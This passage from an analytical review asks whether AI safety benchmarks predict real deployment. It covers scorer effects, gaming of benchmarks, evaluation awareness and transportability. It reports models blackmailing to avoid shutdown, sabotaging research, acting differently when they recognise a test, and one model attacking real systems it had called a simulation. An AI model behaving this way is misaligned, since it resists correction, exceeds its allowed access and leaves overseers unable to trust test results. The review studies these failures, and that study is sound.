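A company might want to average a model's results over several benchmarks and scaffolds to obtain one overall safety score. Gringras estimated how well such an average would distinguish between models, using the generalizability coefficient, G. It treats the four scaffolds and four benchmarks as samples from larger collections and asks how much of the variation between models' averages would carry over to new samples:

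G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/4 + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(remainder)/16].

V(model) is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds and benchmarks. The next two terms are interactions, and the remainder contains everything specific to one combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. Averaging over more conditions shrinks these terms. Uniform shifts do not appear in the formula because a scaffold that lowers every model's score equally does not change the differences between models.

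The estimate of G was 0.251. G can replace the reliability ρ in Kelley's formula, which moves a score towards its group's average. A model that scores 10 points above average on these benchmarks and scaffolds should then score about 2.5 points above average on a new set. The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, so the expected advantage could be anywhere from 0 to almost 9 points.

The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation used only five models. The estimate rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to zero if the analysis includes records that Gringras excluded, such as those from the wrong version of a model. The result gives a company no basis for approving a model on its overall score alone, though it does not show that the score is worthless.

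Interactions between models and benchmarks account for about 59% of the variance in this analysis, so testing more benchmarks would raise G more than testing more scaffolds. Gringras projects that eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise G to 0.51. A low G does not mean that the individual benchmarks are unreliable. A model may resist flattery and still rely on stereotypes, and if these are separate dispositions, an average of the two scores may not be useful to a forecaster.

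Changing the scaffold can change a particular safety score a lot even when its average effect is small. In the same study, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in individual answers, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but DeepSeek's truthfulness score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds. The small average can give false reassurance because large effects may cancel or occur in only a few combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

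### Swapping prompts and scorers

Two benchmarks can disagree because of their prompts or their scorers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Emaan Bilal Khan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell separated these two effects by pairing every prompt set from five benchmarks with every scorer. Thirteen open models each answered every prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same responses.

A model's measured rate of unsafe responses had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the researchers changed only the scorer and 9.9 points when they changed only the prompts. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models, but the researchers call this comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

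One scorer counted almost any answer as unsafe. It flagged 97% of the responses to its own benchmark's prompts, while the other four flagged between 12% and 45% of the same responses, so the models' behaviour cannot explain the gap. The most consistent scorer flagged a response only if it contained specific harmful details, and its results varied by only 5.6 points between prompt sets. This consistency does not show that the scorer was accurate, because a scorer that never flagged anything would also be perfectly consistent.

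A scorer that is harsher on every model mostly shifts all their scores by a similar amount, which doesn't change their ranking. The researchers therefore also compared ranks, leaving out the scorer that flagged nearly everything. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models modified to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. Between these extremes, a model specialised for finance moved across nine places and a medical one across six. A buyer could rely on any of these combinations to rule out the worst models, but not to choose between two ordinary ones.

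The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud but 0.29 for privacy. Many of the responses that scorers disagreed on explained something sensitive, such as how data breaches expose personal information, without giving usable instructions. Some scorers count such an explanation as harmful, while others count a response as harmful only if it gives step-by-step help.

Gringras found that a poor scorer can also make a scaffold appear to have effects it doesn't have. An early version of the study used keywords to detect refusals. One measure of DeepSeek's refusals fell 14.2 points under a scaffold when scored by keywords, but rose 3.6 points when scored by an AI judge. Relying on keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

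### Whether different benchmarks agree

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several agent-safety benchmarks on the same models. In R-Judge, a model judges whether a recorded agent session was unsafe. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Among 18 models, skill at recognising harmless sessions had almost no correlation with AgentHarm performance (rank correlation +0.02). Among the first seven, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety because models that were better at recognising harmless sessions tended to do worse on AgentHarm.

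Chance can easily produce such a pattern in a small sample. With seven models and no true relation, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.41. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. We can't conclude even from all 18 models that the true correlation is near zero, because leaving out one developer's models could move the estimate as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

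In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared how four benchmarks ranked twelve models. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). This corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks, which is well within the range of chance.

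The disagreement is less general than the figure suggests. Only 11 models had complete results, and ten of them scored zero on InjecAgent, a test of resistance to planted instructions, so one of the four rankings was almost entirely a tie. The benchmarks also cover different risks. A model that refuses to help criminals may still obey an instruction hidden in an email, so a low correlation between tests of these two behaviours would not mean that either test is wrong.

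The results on AgentDojo, another test of planted instructions, deserve particular caution because they could reflect a scoring error. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were scored as following the attacker every time, while Grok 4.20, the least safe model on two other benchmarks, had the lowest failure rate. Li and colleagues interpret this as a real weakness of capable agents that follow every instruction, and point out that the rankings were similar across most of the test's simulated workplaces. But swapped labels for success and failure would produce the same pattern in every workplace, so the similar rankings cannot rule out this error.

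Li and colleagues also catalogued 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and noted that nobody had validated the results against incidents in real deployments. Low agreement between these benchmarks means that a buyer cannot substitute one for another, but without incident data the buyer cannot tell which would predict failures in their own deployment.

### An early warning that did not work well

Developers also use tests to predict the results of later tests. In 2024, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built two sets of tests related to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with the wishes of its developers or users. The first set measured abilities that scheming seemed to require, such as reasoning about oneself and about what other people know. The second, completed seven months later, measured scheming itself. If the precursor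 tests worked, low scores on them would have meant that a model could not yet scheme.

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compared precursor tests with scheming tests on 22 models, running each test 100 times per model. The precursors had low to medium predictive power, depending on the analysis. The easy precursors were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. For many possible thresholds, some models scored below the warning level on the precursors but above the corresponding level on the scheming tests.

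The hard precursors often depended on a single unexpected insight. In one task, the model had to write an email containing a word that a filter replaced with random characters. The easy version told the model about the filter, and the hard version did not. Even very capable models often failed to check how their text had changed, and scored zero. They could still succeed at a scheming test that did not require this insight. Apollo Research describes the analysis as less rigorous than a full paper, but concludes that the precursors were clearly not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. It recommends testing the ability of interest directly where possible.

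### Whether safety scores mostly measure capability

The precursor scores also correlated at 0.82 with a general measure of capability, compared with 0.41 for the scheming scores. More broadly, *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found high correlations for about half of the benchmarks. Developers could therefore present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. Truthfulness scores rose strongly with capability, bias scores had little relation to it, and more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. A low correlation did not make a benchmark good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

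A score that measures capability can still be useful to a forecaster, but it misleads if capability helps in one context and does harm in another.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of such a reversal. They combined results from two knowledge tests into a capability score and compared it with three separately measured outcomes. More capable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks (rank correlation +0.60), but they also tended to be less safe in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). Capability had almost no relation to jailbreak resistance (+0.08). When they extended the last two comparisons to about 40 models, the correlation with safety in the fictional scenarios became −0.16 and the correlation with jailbreak resistance became +0.34, so neither relation is well established. They stress that none of the three outcomes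 is an estimate of harm in deployment.

The scoring rule alone can determine whether a benchmark appears to track capability. R-Judge's standard score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe sessions a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Models' F1 scores correlated with MMLU at +0.76, but the share of harmless sessions the same models recognised as harmless correlated with it at only +0.16. F1 also rewards indiscriminate warnings. A program that calls every session unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, even though all five could tell safe and unsafe sessions apart to some extent.

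Other results suggest that some safety scores measure more than capability. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for their capability score, AgentHarm and the jailbreak test still had a correlation of +0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests. However, AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so weak models can look safer than they are. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models, had the safest AgentHarm score.

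After the same adjustment for capability, the developer also accounted for about a third of the variation in models' ranks on the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and more than half on the jailbreak test. A forecaster who replaced these safety tests with a general capability score would miss these differences between developers.

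## When the score or the test changes the behaviour

A new scaffold or scorer changes a benchmark score even when nobody has a stake in the result. But developers have a stake in safety scores, and they can train a model to score higher without making it safer. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In both cases, the benchmark helps cause the change that makes its scores fail to predict deployment behaviour.

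### A game between an insurer and a driver

Kühne and colleagues study forecasts that other people have a reason to influence. In their prediction-intervention game, a leader first commits to a formula that predicts an outcome, Y. A follower then examines the formula and changes some of the predictors to suit their own goal. The leader knows which predictors the follower can change, but may not know the goal.

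In their example, the leader is a car insurer that sets premiums by predicting whether a driver will make a claim. Its formula uses the number of safety features in the car, which affects the risk of a claim, and the car's colour, which only correlates with claims. Drivers can find out what lowers the price by requesting quotes online. Adding safety features lowers both the predicted and the actual risk, but choosing another colour lowers only the predicted risk.

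The follower may change how a predictor arises but not the mechanism that produces Y, so the relation between Y and its direct causes stays the same whatever the follower does. Drivers can still lower a forecast that uses only causes, but they have to lower their actual risk to do it. As before, a fixed relation does not guarantee constant accuracy.

Something similar happened with American credit scores, which counted credit cards that an applicant could use without being liable for the debt. Some companies charged a fee to add applicants, in name only, to a stranger's well-kept account. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moved 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit category, although their repayment behaviour had not changed. FICO, which develops credit scores, planned to stop counting cards that applicants weren't liable for, but gave them less weight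 instead after warnings that ignoring them might be illegal. Ignoring them would have made little difference to overall accuracy but worsened forecasts for people with few accounts of their own.

### What a stable blanket adds

A formula based only on causes may leave out useful information. In the crop example, the drone's estimate is a side effect of crop height, yet adding it to the formula halved the variance that rainfall left unexplained. A leader can safely use the estimate if nobody can tamper with the drone.

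A stable blanket consists of the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y that the follower cannot influence even indirectly, and any other direct causes of those effects. If the follower can tamper with the drone, only rainfall remains in the stable blanket.

Kühne and colleagues prove that a formula based on the stable blanket has the lowest expected error, in every environment, of any formula that avoids the effects of Y within the follower's reach. In the game, it does at least as well as a formula based on causes against two common kinds of follower. One tries to maximise the leader's error, and the other wants a favourable prediction but is penalised for changing the predictors. If the follower has other goals, the formula based on causes can do better.

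Excluding every variable the follower can affect can also waste information. Suppose Y is the result of a coin toss, and a follower who knows the result sets a switch. A sensor always reports the coin correctly when the switch is off, but is wrong 10% of the time when it is on. Because the follower can affect the sensor, the stable blanket is empty and the leader forecasts 50% every time, with a mean squared error of 0.25. The leader could keep that error at or below 0.09 by using the sensor. Kühne and colleagues have to assume that the follower can make the excluded variables useless in order to prove that the stable blanket gives the best worst-case result of any formula.

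The proofs also assume that the leader knows the true relation between the predictors and Y. A leader who estimates it from limited data will have a formula that is less accurate for some predictor values, and the follower can move towards those values.

### Benchmarks as targets

Suppose a regulator announces that it will approve models with high enough benchmark scores. The regulator is the leader and each developer is a follower. A developer can try to raise the score by improving the dispositions that cause the model's deployment behaviour, or by training the model on prompts that resemble the benchmark, which may not improve that behaviour. The guarantee for causes does not help the regulator, who can observe the score but not the dispositions behind it.

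The size of the problem depends on how much score gains differ between developers. The earlier invented benchmark has a mean score of 50, a variance of 80 in dispositions and 20 in error, and a failure rate of 1,000 − 10θ per 100,000 conversations. Suppose that after the announcement, training raises scores by an average of 10 points, with a variance of 60 between models, and leaves dispositions unchanged.

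The average model now scores 60. The old line predicts 420 failures for it, but it still has 500. The variance of the scores has risen from 100 to 160, so true differences between models account for only half of it, and each extra point predicts 5 fewer failures instead of 8. The old line predicts 300 failures for models that score 75, but they now average 425. The prediction error is therefore largest for the highest-scoring models, which the regulator is most likely to approve.

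A private test could still work if developers cannot train for it. Kühne and colleagues tried something comparable with a device that measures light at several positions, letting a follower alter the readings at one of them. A formula that used every reading was easy to manipulate. A statistical method with data from three environments instead chose the light source's settings and the sensors the follower could not alter, and its error was lower. Those sensors did not cause the outcome, but the researchers suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as background light, affected both the sensors' readings and the outcome. Dispositions similarly affect both a private test score and deployment behaviour. A private test would lose this advantage if developers learned enough from repeated results to train for it.

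### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compares training that resembles a test with training that does not. The test puts an AI agent in three fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The others involve sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three scenarios, after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

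| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid misbehaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas and answers of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

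In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only answers questions in a chat, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma and can act on it with tools. The two largest improvements therefore came from very different training but ended with almost the same score.

The models performed differently in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations than the test. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits. The model trained on advice did best, although the test scores alone gave no reason to prefer it.

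Kutasov and colleagues see the same pattern in released models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone during the test. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

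Other training also carried over. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The same training may not carry over equally well in every model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on documents they had trained on earlier.

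None of these experiments measured deployment behaviour. The audits are also tests, and Anthropic noted in August 2026 that such evaluations are "only proxies for real-world misalignment". New tests can reveal failures that the old ones missed. A year after Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

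### How often models recognise a test

Even if developers ignore a benchmark, a model may behave differently while taking it. Kühne and colleagues cite a study of a similar problem in car insurance. Insurers monitored drivers for a limited period to set their premiums, but the drivers changed their behaviour during that period, which made the insurers' predictions worse.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, correct or not, that it is being tested. The term does not imply consciousness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. A monitor checked the original model's written reasoning for mentions of being in an alignment test. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade the model's work. The table gives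 the percentage of transcripts that met each description.

| Source of transcripts | Judged a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Scheming tests | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Reward-hacking tests (cheating on tasks) | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00 | 0 | 29.06 |
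| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

The copy usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution". In real conversations, its false alarms mostly came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

The first column shows only that the transcripts contained enough clues to recognise the test, because the copy had the complete transcript and was asked directly. It does not measure how often the original model noticed the test. The figures in the second column may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. In the scheming tests, the true rate of recognition could therefore be anywhere between about 27% and 100%.

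Deployment simulation came close to real use on all three measures, but the result covers only chat with one model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. A benchmark that predicted older models' behaviour well may therefore predict newer models' behaviour less well, even if its prompts and scorer stay the same.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

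Recognising a test could raise or lower a model's safety score. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may try to pass the test, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because there seem to be no real consequences. An earlier version of the paper, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), found that test awareness significantly affected safety behaviour, but that the effect differed between models.

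Several studies report that models which mention a test also refuse more often and get higher safety scores, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). The request itself, rather than awareness of the test, might explain this correlation, because a crude request for bomb-making instructions looks like a test and is also easy to refuse.

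Experiments that change a model's internal activity are better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers identify a pattern of activity associated with tests, weaken it, and observe what the model does. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which weakening some of these patterns made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. Anthropic repeated the experiment on a later model and reported, in a system card passage reproduced on Ivanov's forum page, that weakening one pattern led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". Weakening other test-related patterns, or random ones as a control, had much smaller effects. The result suggests that recognising a test can improve a model's score, but a pattern associated with tests may also affect behaviour in other ways.

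Other evidence suggests that many models recognise tests without changing their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in open models, although it examined the behavioural effect in depth in just one model. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which the rate of complying with requests differed between settings by more than 1% in only five models. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a model's score is inflated because it often recognises tests.

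A model that rarely mentions being tested may still be influenced by the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a gap between models' internal signals of a test and what they wrote. It also cites an experiment in which training models on documents about how evaluations work raised their safety scores, though the models did not mention a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that different ways of describing a test in the reasoning are associated with different behaviour, so a single overall rate of mentions can mislead.

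### When models treated the real internet as a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a secret on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way in its reasoning. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but during the task it usually explained it away or ignored it.

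In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic now thinks it put too much weight on what the models said they believed. The September assessment instead attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness.

To find out what affected the models' actions, Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with edited evidence. At one decision point, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 11% of runs, which rose to about 88% when there were stronger signs of a real internet. The model went beyond its test environment in about 45% of runs in both conditions. An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for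 a simulated alternative.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded more to information about permission than to evidence that its target was real. It recognised that the target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model acted against it (69% of runs before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read information. A direct message from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

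Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed to the mistake about the internet. Models do much of their training in simulations, so they may assume they are in one when they are unsure. A simulated test can make a model look safer than it is if the model behaves well because it recognises the test, or more dangerous than it is if the model takes more risks because nothing seems real.

Anthropic's later simulations illustrate the second problem. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The automated auditor had also been trying to provoke harmful actions. Anthropic therefore warns against reading these percentages as rates for real use. But its test results before release had been too optimistic.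 They showed no sign of misbehaviour this severe, because none of the cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed evidence about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

### When every environment looks like a test

An invariance test can miss the effect of recognition completely. Suppose a team compares a chatbot, a coding agent and an email agent, all in the laboratory, and models recognise each setting as a test. In the earlier regression for comparing two contexts, replace E with R, which is 0 in settings that look like tests and 1 in real use:

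Y = a + bS + cR + d(R × S) + noise.

R is 0 in all the team's data, so the terms with c and d disappear. The data would look the same whether real use added no failures or 500 per 100,000 conversations. The benchmark could pass a strict equivalence test in all three settings either way, and adding more models or laboratory settings of the same kind would not show which is true.

The team can estimate c and d only if R varies. One way to vary it is to run the same tasks in versions that differ in how much they resemble a test, including some based on real conversations. Task difficulty and the model's permissions should stay the same across versions. Otherwise, the team might mistake the effect of an easier task or a clearer prohibition for an effect of realism. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a benchmark that does part of this, with paired tasks and separate clues that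 researchers can switch on or off. It also reports that models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests.

The versions also have to differ enough in how often the model recognises them as tests. Suppose a model gives a safe answer 98% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time when it does not. If it recognises the least realistic version every time and the most realistic one 80% of the time, its safety rate falls by 1.6 percentage points, from 98% to 96.4%. A team that accepts differences of up to 2 points might call the two versions equivalent. But if the model took only 5% of real conversations for tests, its safety rate in real use would be 90.4%, which is 7.6 points lower than on the least realistic version. The team should therefore measure how often the model recognises each version as a test and compare that with how often it takes real conversations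 for tests.

Making the scenario more detailed may not be enough to make models less likely to recognise a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. As with scaffolds, the team should look at each model separately, since opposite effects can cancel in the average. It should measure the models' actions as well as their statements about their surroundings, because Mythos 5's statements changed with the evidence while its actions mostly stayed the same.

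## Which deployment shifts the test can represent

Laboratory tests and real use can differ in more ways than whether the model recognises that it is being tested. A company may attract new users, retrain the model, connect it to other tools, or run it long enough for very rare failures to appear. An invariance test compares settings that have outcome data, so whether it can be used for a given shift depends on what the shift changes. Sometimes a team already has enough data, but more often it has to collect new data, and for some shifts there are none to collect.

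### A changed mix of uses

People may use a model for the same things as before but in different proportions. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 chat conversations and in 200 of every 100,000 agentic ones. If 5% of use is agentic, the overall failure rate per 100,000 is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5.

If half of use is agentic, the overall failure rate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 200 = 105. The model behaves as before within each kind of use, but a forecaster who kept the old overall rate would underestimate failures by a factor of more than five.

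A new mix of uses can also make a benchmark fail an invariance test. In the invented figures for consumer chat and the email agent, a model with score S had 10 × (100 − S) failures in chat and 800 + 20 × (100 − S) as an email agent. A company with 5% email use would therefore see 40 + 10.5 × (100 − S) failures, and one with 50% email use would see 400 + 15 × (100 − S). The intercept and slope both differ, so the score alone does not have an invariant relation to failures, but the score and type of use together do, because the line for each use is the same at both companies. A team that records the type of use can fit a line for each one and weight the forecasts by the new proportions.

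### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this kind of weighting is justified. They use selection diagrams, which are causal graphs where a square node points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the population researchers studied and the one they want to know about. Leaving out a square means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both.

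In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. A square points to age but none points to the outcome, so the effect at each age should be the same in both cities. The transport formula is then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where the sum runs over ages z, the asterisk stands for New York, and do(x) means that researchers assign treatment x instead of merely observing who takes it. The first factor comes from the trial in Los Angeles, and the second needs only the ages of New Yorkers. If x is the choice of model, z the type of use and y a failure, this is the calculation that gave 19.5 and 105.

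A square that points to the outcome means that failures may arise differently in the new population. Invariant causal prediction also excludes this kind of change, and weighting cannot correct for it. If every variable has a square, the two populations share no mechanism, so we can learn nothing about the new population from the old study.

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers readily list threats to generalisation but seldom state the assumptions that would permit it, because they look prudent when they list threats and invite criticism when they state assumptions. To draw a selection diagram, a developer who follows the EU code of practice would have to state which mechanisms stay the same, as well as how the test environment differs from the real world.

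### When weighting gives the wrong answer

In *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) explain two conditions for transportability. The effect within each group must be the same in the study and the target population, and every group in the target population must have had some chance of entering the study.

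Suppose a new context consists of 85% chat, 5% agentic use and 10% telephone calls, which nobody has tested. The overall failure rate per 100,000 uses is 18.5 plus a tenth of the rate for calls. If calls fail as rarely as chats, the total is 19.5, but if 2,000 of every 100,000 calls fail, it is 218.5. The old data fit both totals equally well. The other condition fails if, for instance, a software update doubles the agentic rate to 400. If half of use were agentic, the true overall rate would then be 205, while the weighted forecast would still be 105. An invariance test could detect either problem, but it would need outcomes from telephone calls for the first and from the updated agent for the second.

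Benchmarks may leave out much of what people ordinarily ask. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the harmful requests in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The paper argues that when a model does no harm on a benchmark, the result is therefore uninformative about deployment unless a further assumption links benchmark results to deployment, and that adding prompts of the same kind would not fix this. The benchmark prompts might still resemble what real attackers write, but checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks, which does not seem to exist.

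The groups must also reflect what affects failures. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this by replacing age with language skill, which is related to age but affects neither the treatment nor its result. New Yorkers might differ in skill because they are older, or because they learn languages earlier. The recorded data can look the same either way, but only a difference in age would change the treatment's effect.

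A company would have the same problem if it recorded how long conversations were but not which ones were agentic. Suppose 80% of agentic conversations and 10% of chats are long. With 5% agentic use, 13.5% of all conversations are long. In a new context, 45% are long, and weighting by length gives a forecast of 36.5 failures per 100,000. If conversations are longer because half of them are now agentic, the true rate is 105. If agentic use is still 5% and people are writing more, the true rate is 19.5. The forecast is too low in the first case and too high in the second, and the company cannot tell from the lengths alone which case it is in.

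*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a related limit. Weighting by users' stable attributes can correct for a change in who the users are, but not for a change in what otherwise similar users do.

Even when the assumptions hold, weighting can be imprecise. A sample of 100,000 conversations with 5% agentic use would contain about 10 failures among its 5,000 agentic conversations. The 95% interval for the agentic failure rate would run from about 96 to 368 per 100,000, so the forecast for a context with half agentic use could range from about 53 to 189 per 100,000, even if the chat rate were known exactly. Frattini and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation where experienced programmers seldom took part in an experiment. Weighting corrected the bias, but the estimates varied widely because they depended on a few heavily weighted people. Fitting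 a separate regression to each treatment group was more accurate. A team that expects agentic use to grow should therefore make agentic conversations a larger share of its sample than they are of current use.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark designers publish scores weighted for a few typical deployment settings. Many benchmarks now report a simple average. Weighting would require a separate score for each task and data on how often people perform it. The weighted scores would correct for the mix of tasks, but they would still depend on the assumption that models fail as often on real tasks as on the benchmark's versions, as do the exposure estimates of Yu and colleagues.

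### A model that changes after the test

Companies often adapt a model after its developer has tested it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied the effect of making models sound friendlier. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the results. They then gave the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

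The warm versions made more errors than the originals on all four sets of questions, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. When the user also expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points. Yet the two versions did about equally well on MMLU and a mathematics benchmark, and they refused the harmful requests in AdvBench at similar rates. The one exception was the smallest model, whose warm version scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU.

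If we treat these three benchmarks as S and the rate of wrong answers as a stand-in for Y, training raised Y but barely changed S. A forecaster who used the line for the original models would underestimate errors by an average of about seven per 100 questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original to 13 points below, so further training alone does not explain the warm models' higher error rates. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. A company could therefore make a forecast less reliable just by changing the system prompt.

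The extra errors appeared on published question sets, including MedQA and TruthfulQA, and a company that reran those on its warm model would probably have noticed them. The study therefore doesn't show that benchmarks in general would miss the problem. The researchers also did not measure real use, and they acknowledge that people may rarely combine a factual question with a personal disclosure.

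An invariance test can include this shift by treating the original and adapted models as two environments, but it needs outcomes from the adapted models. A correction learned from one company's warm model may not work for another's. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak, a weakness that the plain requests in AdvBench had not revealed. They reduced this weakness by training on conversations in which disagreeable users received warm, calming replies. Two models that sound equally friendly could therefore differ in safety because they were trained on different conversations.

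### People who act on the answers

A benchmark scores a model's answer, but the outcome often depends on what a person tells the model and does with its reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants read about a medical problem as if it were their own, then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be relevant. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

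The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with another language model playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

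People who used their normal sources named relevant conditions significantly more often than those who used a model, and did about as well at choosing the level of care.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below the 94.9% they achieved with the full scenario, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. An even larger loss came afterwards, when participants left the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were right. The conditions that participants finally listed were only slightly better, with 38.7% right.

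Scores on relevant MedQA questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it succeeded. Tests with simulated patients did not predict participants' results much better. When participants' results were regressed on simulated results, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing care. Recalibration cannot make a test predictive when the slope is near zero.

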